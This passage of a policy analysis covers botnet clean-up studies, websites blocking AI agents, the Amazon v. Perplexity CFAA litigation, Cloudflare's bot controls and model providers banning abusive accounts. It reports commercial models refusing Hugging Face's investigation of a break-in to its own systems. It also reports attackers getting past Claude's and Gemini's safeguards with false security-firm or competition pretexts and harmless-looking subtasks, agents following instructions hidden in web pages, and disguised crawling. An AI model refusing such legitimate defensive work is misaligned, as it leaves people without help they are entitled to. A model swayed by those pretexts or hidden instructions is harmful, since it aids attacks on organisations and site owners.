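To find out which internet providers had the most infected customers, van Eeten and colleagues set a trap for spam and recorded 138 million network addresses that contacted it from 2005 to 2008. Ten providers accounted for about 30 percent of the addresses, and 50 accounted for more than half. A government trying to reduce infections could therefore start with a few dozen well-known companies instead of many thousands.

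Large providers have more infected customers, but even providers of similar size often differed a hundredfold in the number of infected addresses. Within one country, the gap could still be tenfold or more. Thirty-four providers were among the worst 50 in all four years. The most likely explanation is that some providers did much more about infections than others.

Many internet providers did little about infected customers. One provider with over four million customers contacted about 1,000 of them a month. If just 1 percent of its customers were infected, over 40,000 would have needed contacting.

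Several governments set up national centres to help fight botnets. Germany's centre notified infected customers through their internet providers and offered free removal tools and a call centre. The Internet Governance Project's *New OECD study on role of ISPs in fighting infected machines* (2010) reported that a version of van Eeten and colleagues' research found that government efforts seemed to reduce infections.

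Asghari and colleagues then tested the national centres using the Conficker botnet. Its operators had abandoned it, so changes in its size mainly reflected clean-up. They used six years of sinkhole records to estimate how fast infections fell in 62 countries. In the median country, infections fell by 37 percent a year, which would leave about a tenth of the original infections after five years. Countries with national centres did no better than the rest (p = 0.54, so chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about half the time).

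The two results don't necessarily conflict. The earlier study covered a broad range of policies and botnets, while the later one covered one kind of centre and one dormant botnet. Only about seven of the 62 countries had centres, so the later study could have missed a modest benefit. Internet service providers may also have ignored Conficker because it no longer seemed dangerous. That would have been a mistake, because about 15 percent of the addresses infected with GameOver Zeus also appeared in the Conficker records, or 6 percent when the researchers compared the lists day by day.

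### The quarantine experiment

For *Cleaning Up the Internet of Evil Things* (2019), Çetin, Gañán and colleagues worked with a European internet service provider to test what makes customers remove Mirai. They randomly assigned infected customers to three groups. The provider quarantined one group, emailed another and told the third nothing for 14 days. Quarantined customers could reach only 41 websites, including webmail, online banking and security tools. They could end the quarantine by filling out a form saying what they had done to fix the problem.

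| Group | Customers | Clean after 14 days | Median time infected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quarantine and email | 40 | 92% | 26 hours |
| Email only | 40 | 77% | 74 hours |
| No notice | 43 | 74% | 66 hours |

Quarantining customers measurably helped remove Mirai, while emailing them did not. Most quarantined customers would have got rid of it anyway, since restarting a device removes it. For every 100 customers in quarantine, about 18 more were clean after two weeks than would have been if the provider had done nothing. Because the groups were small, the true figure could be from about 3 to 33. Newer malware that survives a restart would probably be harder to remove, with or without a quarantine.

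Many quarantined customers misunderstood the problem, and about a third ran a virus scanner on their computer, which does nothing for an infected camera. But many also unplugged the device, which worked. In an earlier group of 97 quarantined customers, only 5 percent became infected again over the next five months. The researchers could not fully explain this low rate, because vulnerable devices in their laboratory picked up Mirai again within minutes.

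Quarantine also caused problems, even though the provider had correctly identified the infections. In that earlier group, 18 customers said they could not work and five threatened to cancel their contracts. About half of all quarantined customers called the help desk, compared with 7.5 percent of those who received only an email. The provider paid for those calls, while most of the benefit went to the people Mirai would have attacked. Çetin and colleagues suggest that governments may have to make providers liable before many adopt quarantine.

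The provider also saw only part of the problem because it relied on daily reports from Shadowserver, which listed about a tenth as many infected addresses as the researchers could see.

### Where agents differ from botnets

If an agent uses a commercial AI model, the provider's servers work somewhat like a botnet's control server. The provider can close the customer's account and stop every agent that depends on it, without a court order and without leaving infected devices behind. But the customer may open another account, unless measures such as know-your-customer rules for cloud hosts make that difficult. The customer may also move to another provider, much as IPIDEA bought capacity from its rivals.

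An operator with a private copy of a model has no outside control channel for police to shut down, so they would have to find and seize the machine. Defenders could exploit even Sality, a botnet with no central server, because its machines depended on lists of their neighbours. Independent agents don't need to communicate with each other, so they lack this weakness. As with Mirai's source code, nobody can recall an open-weight model once other people have copies.

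Clean-up makes even less sense for an agent that someone chose to run on their own laptop. Mirai's victims had no reason to keep the malware, but the owner of a useful agent would probably switch it back on after a quarantine. Police could justify deleting Qakbot because it was on victims' computers without their permission, but they would need a different justification for deleting software the owner had installed.

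People who install apps that offer money for "unused bandwidth" fall between these cases. They have agreed to share a connection, but may not realise that criminals will use it to break into other people's accounts. Google Threat Intelligence Group warns that such apps are a main source of devices for malicious proxy networks.

Botnet malware is also easier to recognise than an abusive agent. Mirai accidentally marks its own traffic by putting the target's address in a part of each message where other software puts a random number. A provider that finds this mark can be fairly sure that the sending device is infected. Agent software has no comparable sign of abuse.

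Botnet tactics are therefore most useful against the residential proxies that some agents rely on. Shutting down a proxy network makes it harder for scrapers and fraudsters to pass as ordinary households, but does not affect an agent that uses its owner's connection. A shutdown could still harm businesses that use proxies legitimately, and enforcers could repeat Microsoft's mistake with No-IP if they give those businesses no chance to object beforehand.

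## What can platforms do by themselves, and whom do they serve?

When an agent runs on its owner's laptop and home connection, there is no botnet or proxy network to dismantle. The website it visits can still block it without help from a court or another company.

### From terms of service to lawsuits

A platform's mildest tool is its terms of service. Pattison and colleagues list common clauses that restrict agents, such as bans on bots, password sharing and using content for AI. These clauses don't stop an agent by themselves, but they may make its visit a breach of contract.

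Rate limits slow or refuse a visitor that sends too many requests. They deal with overload directly, so the platform doesn't need to know whether the visitor is a person. A limit of 60 page requests a minute would stop an agent that reloads a shop's page every half second, but not one that takes a few dozen steps to book a hotel. However, a thousand agents, each on its own home connection, could all stay under the limit and still overload the site.

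Challenges, such as CAPTCHAs, require visitors to prove they are human. Some agents already pass them, and a challenge can also stop an agent the platform wants to admit. Meta's AI assistant, Muse, ran into such checks at Walmart, one of Meta's retail partners, according to InternetUA's *Обмеження та заборони. Сайти блокують ШІ-агентів через ризики для безпеки та бізнесу* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of an Engadget article. Walmart was running ordinary bot checks and was not deliberately blocking Muse.

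If an agent passes for a person, the platform can close the account it uses. Nikita Bier, head of product at X, threatened in 2026 to ban any user who experimented with the kind of automated access that OpenClaw offers. A ban is harsh on real customers, who may lose their order history and the ability to return a purchase, while a fraudster using a stolen account loses very little.

A platform can also send the agent's developer a cease-and-desist letter, a formal demand to stop. One letter can remove a product for all its users. *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2026), from a digital rights group, describes a letter Facebook sent in 2020 to the developers of the Friendly Social Browser, which let people change how Facebook looked to them. A small developer may give in even if the legal claim is weak, because it can't afford to go to court.

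If the developer refuses, the platform can sue. A court can order the developer to stop and to pay damages, but the platform has to name a defendant and prove its case.

### The blocks of autumn 2026

In October 2026, The Verge reported that several websites were refusing agents from Meta, OpenAI, xAI and others. Slashdot's *Websites Are Closing Their Doors to AI Agents* (2026) quotes the article at length.

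| Company | What happened | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | It blocked Muse, and users reported trouble with other agents | Muse violates its site policies |
| JPMorgan Chase, Charles Schwab | They blocked agents from customers' accounts | Security |
| Yelp | It admits only agents that pay for its data | None beyond the licence |
| Delta Air Lines | Agents could not book tickets | It has no booking system for outside agents |
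| Cars.com, Amtrak | Users said their agents had stopped working | None |
| Walmart, Gap, Sephora, Best Buy | They let Muse shop | A partnership with Meta |

The banks have the best security argument, because a mistaken transfer can empty an account, which is far worse than a mistaken grocery order. JPMorgan's chief financial officer, Jeremy Barnum, said that some agents move money by using shared login details and reading the screen, and called these methods unsafe. He also warned that customers who hand over their login details may be liable for what the agent does.

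Yelp's policy has little to do with abuse, since paying a fee does not make an agent safer. Yelp may have a fair claim to be paid for its reviews, but that is a commercial dispute.

The other cases are less clear. The Verge reported that Delta was preventing agents from booking, but Delta did not confirm that it was blocking any on purpose. *Why Some Websites Are Blocking AI Agents From Accessing The Web* (Parvez, 2026) gives three possible causes for a block: a security policy, a filter that mistakes the agent for a scraper, or a deliberate decision to exclude it. The user may see the same failure whatever the cause.

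According to *Websites are closing their doors to AI agents (The Verge)* (Neely, 2026), Meta replied that a company that turns away a personal agent also turns away the customer behind it. The risk of losing customers should discourage shops with many competitors from wrongly blocking agents. Amazon has less to lose, because many of its customers would probably come back and order by hand.

### Amazon sues Perplexity

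Perplexity's Comet is a web browser with an optional agent, called the Assistant, that can shop for its user. Before Comet's release, Amazon told Perplexity that Perplexity's AI products were not allowed to use the Amazon store. The Assistant shopped there anyway. Amazon tried technical blocks and sent Perplexity a cease-and-desist letter. Perplexity accused Amazon of bullying.

Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025, objecting in part that Perplexity had chosen not to send a user-agent string showing when its Assistant was active. Amazon said it would have used that string to block the Assistant, which helps explain why Perplexity didn't send it.

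Amazon relied on the CFAA and a similar California law. To win under the CFAA, it had to show that Perplexity intentionally accessed a computer without authorisation, or beyond what it was authorised to do, and obtained information. It also had to show a loss of at least $5,000 within a year.

Amazon also asked for a preliminary injunction, an order that would keep the Assistant out while the case continued. Courts decide such requests by considering whether the plaintiff is likely to win, whether it would suffer irreparable harm without the order, which side would suffer more from the decision, and whether the order would serve the public interest.

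On March 9, 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney barred Perplexity's agents from protected areas of Amazon's store (Law360, *Judge Enjoins Perplexity AI From Accessing Protected Areas Of Amazon.com*, 2026). Chesney found that Amazon would probably win, though she thought the question was close. The lawyer McCarthy called the decision "a shockingly poor effort" to apply the CFAA to agents (*When Can Amazon Block an Agentic AI Service?*, 2026).

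The injunction never took effect. According to Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, paused it on March 17, the day it was due to begin.

### The Ninth Circuit's ruling

The appeal depended on whether the user or Perplexity enters Amazon's computers when Perplexity's agent shops there. Stockopedia reported that during the argument, Judge Eric Tung suggested one could see the user as "giving the key to Perplexity", which then enters. On August 4, 2026, a panel that included Tung decided that the user enters, and it cancelled the injunction.

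Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) reports that the court found Perplexity's own computers did not communicate with Amazon's. The court then considered whether Perplexity used the Assistant to access Amazon's computers. The CFAA punishes "whoever" accesses a computer, which means a person or a company, and the court held that the Assistant is "a tool, not a person". In its view, the user, not Perplexity, was using that tool.

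The last step is the most debatable, because even if the Assistant is a tool, it could be Perplexity's rather than the user's. Amazon argued that Perplexity's servers actively direct what the Assistant does in password-protected parts of the store. A user may type one sentence, and the servers may then choose dozens of steps. The court nevertheless held that Perplexity's servers did not enter Amazon's merely by receiving screenshots and sending back instructions.

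The judges also applied the rule of lenity, under which courts read an ambiguous criminal law in the defendant's favour. The CFAA is a criminal law as well as a basis for lawsuits. If Perplexity had broken it, customers who sent the Assistant to Amazon might have committed a crime by helping, and the court doubted that Congress wanted that.

Amazon lost on the California law for the same reason, although it had a stronger argument there. That law defines "access" to include instructing a computer or causing input to it. Perplexity's servers send instructions that become clicks on Amazon's site, which arguably fits the definition. The court held that the law still concerns the person who accesses the computer or causes the access, and that this person was the user.

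Amazon's evidence of harm was weak too. It claimed that the Assistant worsened the shopping experience, but the judges found this rather abstract and expected customers to blame the Assistant they had chosen, according to SCC Online's *AI assistant or user?* (2026). Amazon also offered only limited evidence of cybersecurity risks. The court concluded that an injunction would reduce consumer choice and hold back a new technology.

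On August 18, Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider the ruling. It called Perplexity's tool "uniquely reckless", according to Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*. The court left the ruling in place on September 10, MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reported. The lawsuit continues in the lower court.

### Why it mattered where the browser ran

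The ruling depended on how Comet divides the work between the user's computer and Perplexity's servers:

1. The user asks the Assistant to find a product on Amazon.
2. The browser, running on the user's computer, requests a page from Amazon and displays it.
3. The Assistant sends a screenshot of the page to Perplexity's servers.
4. The servers choose the next step and send it back.
5. The Assistant carries out that step in the browser, which sends any new request to Amazon.

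Amazon therefore exchanges data only with its customer's computer. EFF adds that the customer's password stays on that computer. When the customer returns to Amazon, Comet sends back the login cookie, as Chrome or Firefox would.

If the browser ran on Perplexity's servers instead, those servers would contact Amazon directly. The court did not rule on that arrangement, and Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) warns that the result could be different. Wilson Sonsini advises companies that run agents to avoid direct connections between their own systems and other people's websites.

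Developers who follow this advice will put more agents on users' machines, where websites have the most trouble telling them from people. The ruling could therefore make abusive agents harder to spot, even though it concerned an agent doing what its user wanted.

### How the ruling fits with earlier cases

Courts had been narrowing the CFAA for several years, but one older case favoured Amazon.

| Case | What the defendant did | Result under the CFAA |
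|---|---|---|
| *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016) | Used Facebook members' accounts with their consent, after Facebook told it to stop | Violation |
| *Van Buren v. United States* (2021) | Looked up information in a database he could use, but for an improper purpose | No violation |
| *hiQ v. LinkedIn* (2022) | Copied public LinkedIn profiles after a cease-and-desist letter | Not access "without authorization" |
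| *Meta v. BrandTotal* (2022) | Offered a browser extension that collected data Meta had already sent to users | The extension did not access Meta's servers |

Power Ventures ran a website that showed updates from several social networks in one place, and it sent promotional messages through Facebook. Like Perplexity, it had its users' permission and ignored a letter. The Ninth Circuit distinguished the case by noting that the earlier court had mostly discussed whether Power Ventures had authorisation, and had assumed that it accessed Facebook's computers. *Power Ventures* is still good law, so a developer whose own servers log in to customers' accounts could lose.

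In *Van Buren*, the Supreme Court compared access to a gate that is either up or down. Someone who is allowed to open a file does not commit a crime by opening it for a bad reason. The Ninth Circuit held in *hiQ* that a public web page has no gate.

EFF argued that *hiQ* should decide Amazon's case too, since anyone can view most Amazon product pages, and a public page doesn't become private because the visitor is logged in. This argument is convincing for an agent that compares prices, but much less so for one that opens a customer's order history or pays at the checkout, where Amazon restricts access. The court didn't have to settle this, because it had already found that Perplexity accessed nothing.

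### Which claims platforms still have

The judges wrote that they were not creating "a new legal regime governing agentic AI". They left other kinds of claim open, noted in a footnote that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service, and did not order Amazon to admit Comet. Within two months of the ruling, Amazon had blocked Muse, which shows that a platform has little need for the CFAA when it can recognise an agent.

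**Contract** is the most promising claim. hiQ won in the Ninth Circuit but later lost on this ground, when a judge found that its scraping and use of fake profiles had breached LinkedIn's user agreement. The case ended with a $500,000 judgment against hiQ and a permanent injunction. But a contract binds only those who agreed to it. Amazon would have to show that Perplexity accepted its terms, as Amazon's customers have, or that Perplexity wrongly led those customers to break them.

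Amazon could sue the customers themselves, though few shops would want to. In comments published with McCarthy (2026), *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, the law professor Eric Goldman worries that if websites rely more on contracts to keep agents out, people could face serious legal claims for not checking the terms of every site they visited. He also notes that Ticketmaster defeated a maker of ticket-buying software in 2007 on several legal theories, some of which might work against Perplexity.

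**Trespass to chattels** means interfering with someone's movable property, such as a server. In 2000, eBay used this legal claim to stop a company whose crawler generated about 1.5 percent of eBay's daily traffic. In 2003, California's Supreme Court rejected Intel's claim against Hamidi, who had emailed tens of thousands of Intel employees, because the messages had not damaged or impaired the company's computers.

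Agents could easily account for 1.5 percent of a site's traffic, the figure in eBay's case. Platforms told Pattison and colleagues that an agent may generate 20 times as much traffic as a person. At that rate, agents would reach 1.5 percent if only one visitor in about 1,300 used one. But eBay was suing one company over that company's crawler, while traffic from shopping agents comes from many separate customers. A platform would also have to show that the traffic caused harm. Trespass claims are therefore better suited to large volumes of requests than to an agent making a purchase for one customer.

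Platforms might also try claims for unfair competition, or for breaking technical locks under copyright law.

### What platforms do well

Platforms can block an agent within seconds, whereas Amazon waited four months for an injunction, which the appeals court paused eight days later. Platforms also know their own sites, which helps them judge what is harmful. In March 2026, an AI agent called TomWikiAssist began writing and editing Wikipedia articles. Volunteer reviewers soon noticed, the agent admitted what it was, and Wikipedia banned it. An outside agency would have struggled to decide as quickly whether the edits were a problem.

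Platforms also bear some of the costs agents cause, such as extra server capacity and refunds for fraudulent orders. Even an honest user's agent can be dangerous, because it may follow instructions hidden in a malicious web page. A bank that expects to deal with the resulting complaints has good reason to be careful.

Some platform owners claim a broader right to decide who uses their computers. Goldman has some sympathy for this, since Amazon made its wishes clear and websites need the power to fend off attacks. But Goldman expects websites to claim more power than they need. American competition law generally doesn't require a company to help its rivals, as the Supreme Court confirmed in *Verizon v. Trinko* (2004).

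### Blocking rivals and critics

Platforms may block an agent because it competes with them. Amazon has its own shopping assistant, Rufus, which EFF says covers only products sold on Amazon, while Perplexity's Comet can compare prices across shops. Perplexity told the Ninth Circuit that Amazon wanted to promote its own AI tools and "bombard" users with advertisements (Atkins, 2026, *Amazon's Bot Ban Aims To Stifle AI Rivals, 9th Circ. Told*). Amazon also offers Buy for Me, which buys products for its customers on other brands' websites.

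EFF points to airlines, which have used the CFAA against fare-comparison services. It cites an estimate that weakening those services raised some fares by more than 20 percent and cost travellers $7.3 billion a year. The figure shows how much customers can lose when they can't compare prices, but it isn't evidence of Amazon's motives. Amazon could want to exclude a rival and also be right that the rival is unsafe. It is fairer to judge a platform by whether it holds its own agents and its partners' agents to the same security rules.

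The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and Columbia University's Knight First Amendment Institute were more concerned about journalists and researchers, who use automated tools to investigate platforms. In the *Brief of Amici Curiae American Civil Liberties Union* (2026), they argued that a service acting with a user's consent "stands in the user's shoes". They also objected that private companies would be writing criminal law if ignoring a company's letter could make a visit a crime.

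Their best examples concern social media. Researchers at New York University asked volunteers to install a browser extension that shared the political advertisements they saw on Facebook. Meta threatened legal action and said a privacy settlement with the FTC required it to act. The FTC replied that the settlement allowed exceptions for good-faith research. In a survey, 167 academics and researchers reported more than 100 studies of X that had been diverted, stalled or cancelled, and over half of those interviewed feared X would sue them.

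The Knight First Amendment Institute called the August ruling a win for user control and independent research. The ruling removes one serious threat, but a researcher who fears any lawsuit will still worry about a contract claim.

Amazon's critics had the better argument about the CFAA, because Amazon showed little harm and its reading of the law could have made criminals of its own customers. But the critics did not show that Amazon has to serve every agent, and a platform can turn an agent away without accusing anyone of a crime.

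Platforms also face little scrutiny when they block agents without going to court. Perplexity could appeal the injunction, and it won mainly because the judges rejected Amazon's reading of the CFAA. But Amazon didn't have to persuade a judge before it blocked Muse, so Muse's users had no court order to appeal. Someone whose agent stops working on Amtrak's website may not know whether Amtrak blocked it.

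### Delegation, transparency and proportional restriction

Pattison and colleagues propose three principles that would limit what platforms can do.

**Delegation.** People who may use a service should ordinarily be able to use it through an agent. Pattison and colleagues compare the agent to a browser, which users choose for themselves. Platforms can stop customers from lending an account to a friend, but Pattison and colleagues argue that lending is different from using an agent, because the friend might otherwise have paid for access. That reply works well for an agent someone runs at home but is weaker for Comet, because Perplexity benefits as a business when its users shop through Comet.

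Platforms should disclose which agents they block and why, and agents should identify themselves and show that a user has authorised them. If a person could visit a site anonymously, the agent should be able to prove its authorisation without naming that person. These duties depend on each other, because Perplexity had a strong reason to hide the Assistant as long as Amazon planned to block it once identified, and a platform can't make exceptions for legitimate agents if it can't recognise them.

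A platform should restrict agents only to address a concrete risk, and only in proportion to it. The restriction has to reduce that risk, no milder measure should work as well, and the benefits should outweigh the harms. Preventing fraud, limiting server load, protecting privacy and preserving spaces meant for people can justify a restriction, but keeping customers locked in or protecting the platform's own agent cannot.

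A bank could probably justify stopping agents from making transfers on their own. Barring them from accounts completely would be harder to justify if the bank could instead let them read a balance, or ask the customer to approve each payment.

### Objections to the three principles

Websites funded by advertising may lose money when agents visit instead of people. Pattison and colleagues doubt that this justifies blocking agents, since the law lets people use ad blockers. They suggest that agents could make small payments for what they read, and would allow restrictions that reflect real costs. But publishers need income while those payment systems develop, and many would probably put more of their work behind a paywall.

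Another worry is that companies would use delegated agents to collect training data. By one estimate, training crawlers produced up to 32 times as much traffic as user-directed agents in 2025. Pattison and colleagues reply that an agent that gathers training data while running errands goes beyond what its user authorised, so platforms could block it. But a shop can't see what a developer does with the screenshots it receives, so someone would have to inspect the developer's records.

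Platforms will also object that they own their servers. Pattison and colleagues answer that users already rely on screen readers and ad blockers, which change how a site appears without its owner's permission. They accept that *Trinko* makes it hard to force a platform to open under current competition law, so they want new legislation. They note that Senator Mark Warner has drafted an AI AGENT Act. Until such a law exists, they would rely on the FTC.

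### Using the FTC's existing powers

The FTC can already act against deceptive and unfair business practices. A practice is deceptive if it misleads reasonable consumers in a way that is likely to affect their decisions. Suppose a news site sells subscriptions with "full access" but quietly blocks subscribers' agents. Pattison and colleagues think the FTC might have a case if people would have chosen another site had they known.

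A practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that the practice's benefits don't outweigh. Unfairness is harder to prove against a shop that blocks agents, since the customer can usually place the order by hand or go elsewhere. It would be easier to prove if the customer were blind and relied on the agent, or if the platform hid the block.

Pattison and colleagues do not think the FTC could simply declare a right to use agents, because appeals courts have recently struck down several of its major rules. They also suggest that a redesign whose only effect is to exclude rivals' agents might break competition law. A court once found that the medical company C.R. Bard had acted anticompetitively by changing its biopsy gun so that other companies' needles no longer worked in it. A platform would reply that its redesign also improved security, and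 the FTC would have to show that it did not.

The deception power is probably the easiest to use, but it would do little about bans that platforms disclose. The news site could comply by telling subscribers that it blocks agents, as Amazon and JPMorgan already do.

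## What can infrastructure providers do?

Many websites rely on a CDN to recognise bots, and a large CDN can block the same agent on thousands of sites at once. Model providers and cloud hosts can stop an agent from running at all, at least until its operator finds another supplier. These companies can prevent more abuse than a single website can, but their mistakes also affect more people.

### How a CDN recognises bots

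Because Cloudflare serves so many websites, it can learn what a bot's requests look like at one shop and watch for them everywhere else.

In *Unveiling good and bad behaviors on the Agentic Internet*, Lee and Elmore explain that Cloudflare labels requests "definitely automated" if they match a known bot fingerprint and "likely automated" if a machine-learning model flags them as suspicious. Website owners can also turn on Precursor, a script that Cloudflare adds to their pages to track the visitor's cursor movements throughout a visit. In one 24-hour period in August 2026, Precursor made 206 million checks across 73,438 sites.

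Those checks showed that suspicious behaviour often begins partway through a visit, after the visitor would have passed a one-time test such as a CAPTCHA. Control also often passes from a person to an agent and back, for instance when a customer browses by hand and leaves the checkout to an agent. A rule that blocks every session containing automation would block that sale.

Lee and Elmore warn that a bot that always gets the same refusal can experiment until it finds a way through. Cloudflare therefore planned less predictable responses for late 2026. Website owners will be able to answer suspected bots at random, trap them in an endless maze of AI-generated pages, or show them fake prices. They will also be able to queue useful agents, which would deal with overload without turning any away.

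Serving fake prices to an agent could do more harm than simply blocking it. If Cloudflare mistook a customer's shopping agent for a malicious scraper, the agent could report a false price, and the customer might buy elsewhere without learning of the mistake.

### Cloudflare's default settings

A CDN's default settings matter because many site owners will never change them. In July 2026, Cloudflare divided AI traffic into search, training and agents, and let customers control each separately. It also announced that from September 15, new sites would block agents and training crawlers by default on pages with advertisements. In *Your site, your rules*, Cloudflare's Lee and Becker reasoned that an advertisement shows the owner wanted a person to see the page.

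Cloudflare softened this plan on August 21. In *Say it once*, Lee wrote that new customers would start with no blocks unless they said they earned money from ads. Those customers' sites would ask crawlers not to use their pages for training, and Lee did not mention a default block on agents.

Published accounts conflict on whether Cloudflare blocks agents by default. A preview copy of Cloudflare's documentation, dated August 27, still announced the original block, and PPC Land's *Cloudflare blocks opaque AI crawlers from sites that disallow training* listed it as due to begin in September. Lee's post is more specific about what new customers would get, so Cloudflare probably lets agents in by default. Any customer can still block them, either everywhere or only on pages with advertisements.

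Cloudflare also dropped the part of its July plan that would have completely blocked crawlers used for both search and training, such as Googlebot, on sites that block training. About 17 percent of Cloudflare's sites block AI training, according to *Cloudflare drops planned Googlebot block for sites refusing AI training* (Rijo, 2026), and many of them could have disappeared from Google's results. In August, *Report That Cloudflare AI Bot Blocking Prevents Googlebot From Indexing Sites* (Montti, 2026) relayed an anecdotal report that this was already happening.

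Under the August revision, a mixed-purpose crawler can keep its access to sites that refuse training if its operator meets four conditions:

- It obeys a site's request not to train on its pages.
- It lets sites opt out of AI summaries.
- It tells site owners which of their pages were available for training and how those pages performed in search.
- It can show publicly that refusing training doesn't hurt a site's ordinary search results.

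In September, Cloudflare's *Have it both ways* (2026) introduced an "Accountable" label for such crawlers, under a model shared with Apple, Google and Microsoft. Southern (2026) reported in *Cloudflare Lets Sites Disallow AI Training Without Blocking Googlebot* that Google and Apple already honoured requests not to train, and that Microsoft's Bing planned to honour them in robots.txt from early 2027.

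In *Cloudflare Will Write Your Robots.txt, And It Has A Point*, Manic (2026) objects that Cloudflare's three settings are too broad to let site owners set a separate policy for each crawler. A newspaper that licenses its articles to one AI company and refuses the others would have to turn off Cloudflare's automatic robots.txt and write its own.

### Did Perplexity crawl in disguise?

In 2025, some Cloudflare customers complained that Perplexity was still reading their pages after they had disallowed it in robots.txt and blocked both of its declared bots. Cloudflare's *Perplexity is using stealth, undeclared crawlers to evade website no-crawl directives* (2025) describes how the company investigated. It bought several new domains that no search engine had indexed, told all bots not to access them, and blocked Perplexity's declared bots. It then asked Perplexity what the sites contained and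 got detailed answers.

According to Cloudflare, when a site blocked Perplexity's declared bots, requests arrived from software posing as Chrome on a Mac. They came from changing network addresses outside Perplexity's published list. Cloudflare counted 3 to 6 million disguised requests a day, compared with 20 to 25 million declared ones. When it ran the same test on ChatGPT, OpenAI's bot read robots.txt and stopped.

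Cloudflare removed Perplexity from its list of verified bots and started blocking the disguised traffic, including for customers on free plans.

Perplexity replied in a blog post, *Agents or Bots?* (2025), that its software fetches a page when a user asks a question and does not store the page for training. It also said that Cloudflare had confused it with other customers of BrowserBase, a company that rents out automated browsers. Perplexity said it made fewer than 45,000 requests a day through BrowserBase.

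Cloudflare's test is good evidence that someone fetched the pages for Perplexity despite the blocks. It is weaker evidence for the claim of millions of daily requests, because that count depends on Cloudflare's private method of recognising the crawler. The test also can't show that Perplexity was collecting pages in bulk, since Cloudflare's staff prompted each visit by asking a question. But the customers who complained had also blocked Perplexity-User, the bot that Perplexity sends when a user asks a question. Acting for a user might justify ignoring robots.txt, but it doesn't explain why the requests were disguised.

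Cloudflare investigated the complaint, judged it and imposed the penalty, and no neutral party examined the logs before Cloudflare acted. The company also sells protection against bots.

### Banning accounts at model providers

A model provider typically runs automated classifiers over its customers' instructions, has investigators examine suspicious accounts, and bans the accounts it considers abusive. It can also search its records for other accounts that behave the same way.

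Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* of August 2025 describes a criminal who used Claude Code, its coding agent, to steal data from at least 17 organisations and demand ransoms. Anthropic banned the accounts, built a classifier to detect similar activity, and gave technical details to the authorities. A shop or hospital that recognised the same attacker could have protected only its own systems.

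Anthropic found a larger operation in September 2025. It concluded that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude Code against about 30 organisations and broken into a few of them. The group had told Claude that it worked for a legitimate security firm, and had divided the attack into small tasks that looked harmless. Anthropic spent about ten days mapping the operation, banning accounts and notifying victims as it went.

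Google reported a similar trick that November. Gemini refused to help one user find weaknesses in a computer system, but became more helpful when the user claimed to be in a hacking competition. A stricter model would also refuse real competitors and security staff. Commercial models refused to help Hugging Face when it was investigating a break-in to its own systems.

Between February 2024 and October 2025, OpenAI reported disrupting more than 40 networks of abusive accounts. These reports show that providers can find serious abuse, but not how much they miss. Providers also choose which cases to publish, and have little reason to publicise mistaken bans.

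Bans have little lasting effect on someone who can open new accounts. In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to copy Claude's abilities by training their own models on its answers. One reseller ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and replaced those that Anthropic banned. A fraudster who wanted to attack websites rather than copy a model could use the same reseller.

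A determined user can also go elsewhere. OpenAI reported in February 2026 that ChatGPT had refused to plan a smear campaign against Japan's prime minister. The user later asked it to edit a progress report, which suggested that the campaign had gone ahead without ChatGPT's help. Google found Russian military hackers using malware that got its commands from Qwen, an open-weight Chinese model, through Hugging Face. Google had no account to close, but Hugging Face could have cut off the malware's access to the model.

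Bans are therefore most useful against people who need the best commercial models or haven't prepared a replacement. They also give victims time to respond if the provider warns them.

### Know-your-customer rules for cloud hosts

Some policymakers want cloud hosts to check who their customers are, as banks must. A host can already shut down a server that attacks a website. But if the customer gave a false name and paid with a stolen card, nobody learns who was responsible, and the customer can rent another server within minutes.

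In January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed that American cloud hosts verify the identity of their foreign customers. The hosts would have to collect customers' names, addresses, payment details and IP addresses. A host could avoid some of these duties by running an approved programme to deter abuse. Hosts would also have to report foreign customers who trained large AI models that could be used in cyberattacks.

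The proposal rested on two presidential orders. Donald Trump signed the first, on identity checks, in 2021. Joe Biden signed the second, on AI training, in 2023, and Trump revoked it in January 2025. That removed the main basis for the training reports but left the basis for identity checks. The department had issued no final rule by the start of 2026.

*Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposes that hosts identify only customers who buy enough computing power to train the most advanced models. This threshold would miss most abusive agents. An agent that calls a commercial model needs only a cheap server, because the model provider does the heavy computing.

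Identity checks on every customer would cover agents that run on rented servers, but not those on people's own laptops. The checks would also burden millions of people who rent servers for ordinary purposes. Criminals could evade them by using stolen identities or renting servers in a country without such rules. The checks would help most with attribution, since an investigator who traced an attack to a server would more often find the real name of the customer who rented it.

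### How an agent can sign its requests

Identity checks tell the host who its customer is, but the website still sees only a network address. Web Bot Auth lets an agent's operator identify itself to the website directly. Meunier and Major (2026), in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, set out how it works:

1. The operator creates two linked keys. It keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key at a fixed address on its own website. Only the private key can make a signature, but anyone can use the public key to check one.
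2. The agent adds a signature to each request. The signature covers at least the name of the site it is visiting and the address of the public key, and it includes an expiry time.
3. The site, or its CDN, fetches the public key and keeps a copy for later requests.
4. It checks that the signature matches the key and has not expired.
5. It applies its own policy to that operator, such as admitting the agent, limiting it to 60 requests a minute, or blocking it.

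A signature keeps working when the operator moves to new servers, whereas a list of approved network addresses would need updating.

A valid signature proves only that someone with the operator's private key signed the request. Meunier and Major state that it does not show who runs the agent, whether the agent is harmless, or whether anyone authorised the request. A fraudster can publish a key and sign every attack. If websites block that key's address, the fraudster can set up another one.

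Signatures also have weaknesses. The simplest kind covers the site but not the page, so a dishonest intermediary could copy a signature from one request to another on the same site. Meunier and Major recommend that signatures expire within 24 hours, and let operators cover the page too. Cloudflare recommends about one minute, according to the online guide *web-bot-auth*. If someone steals the private key, the operator can publish a new public key, but websites may accept signatures made with the stolen key until they refresh their copies.

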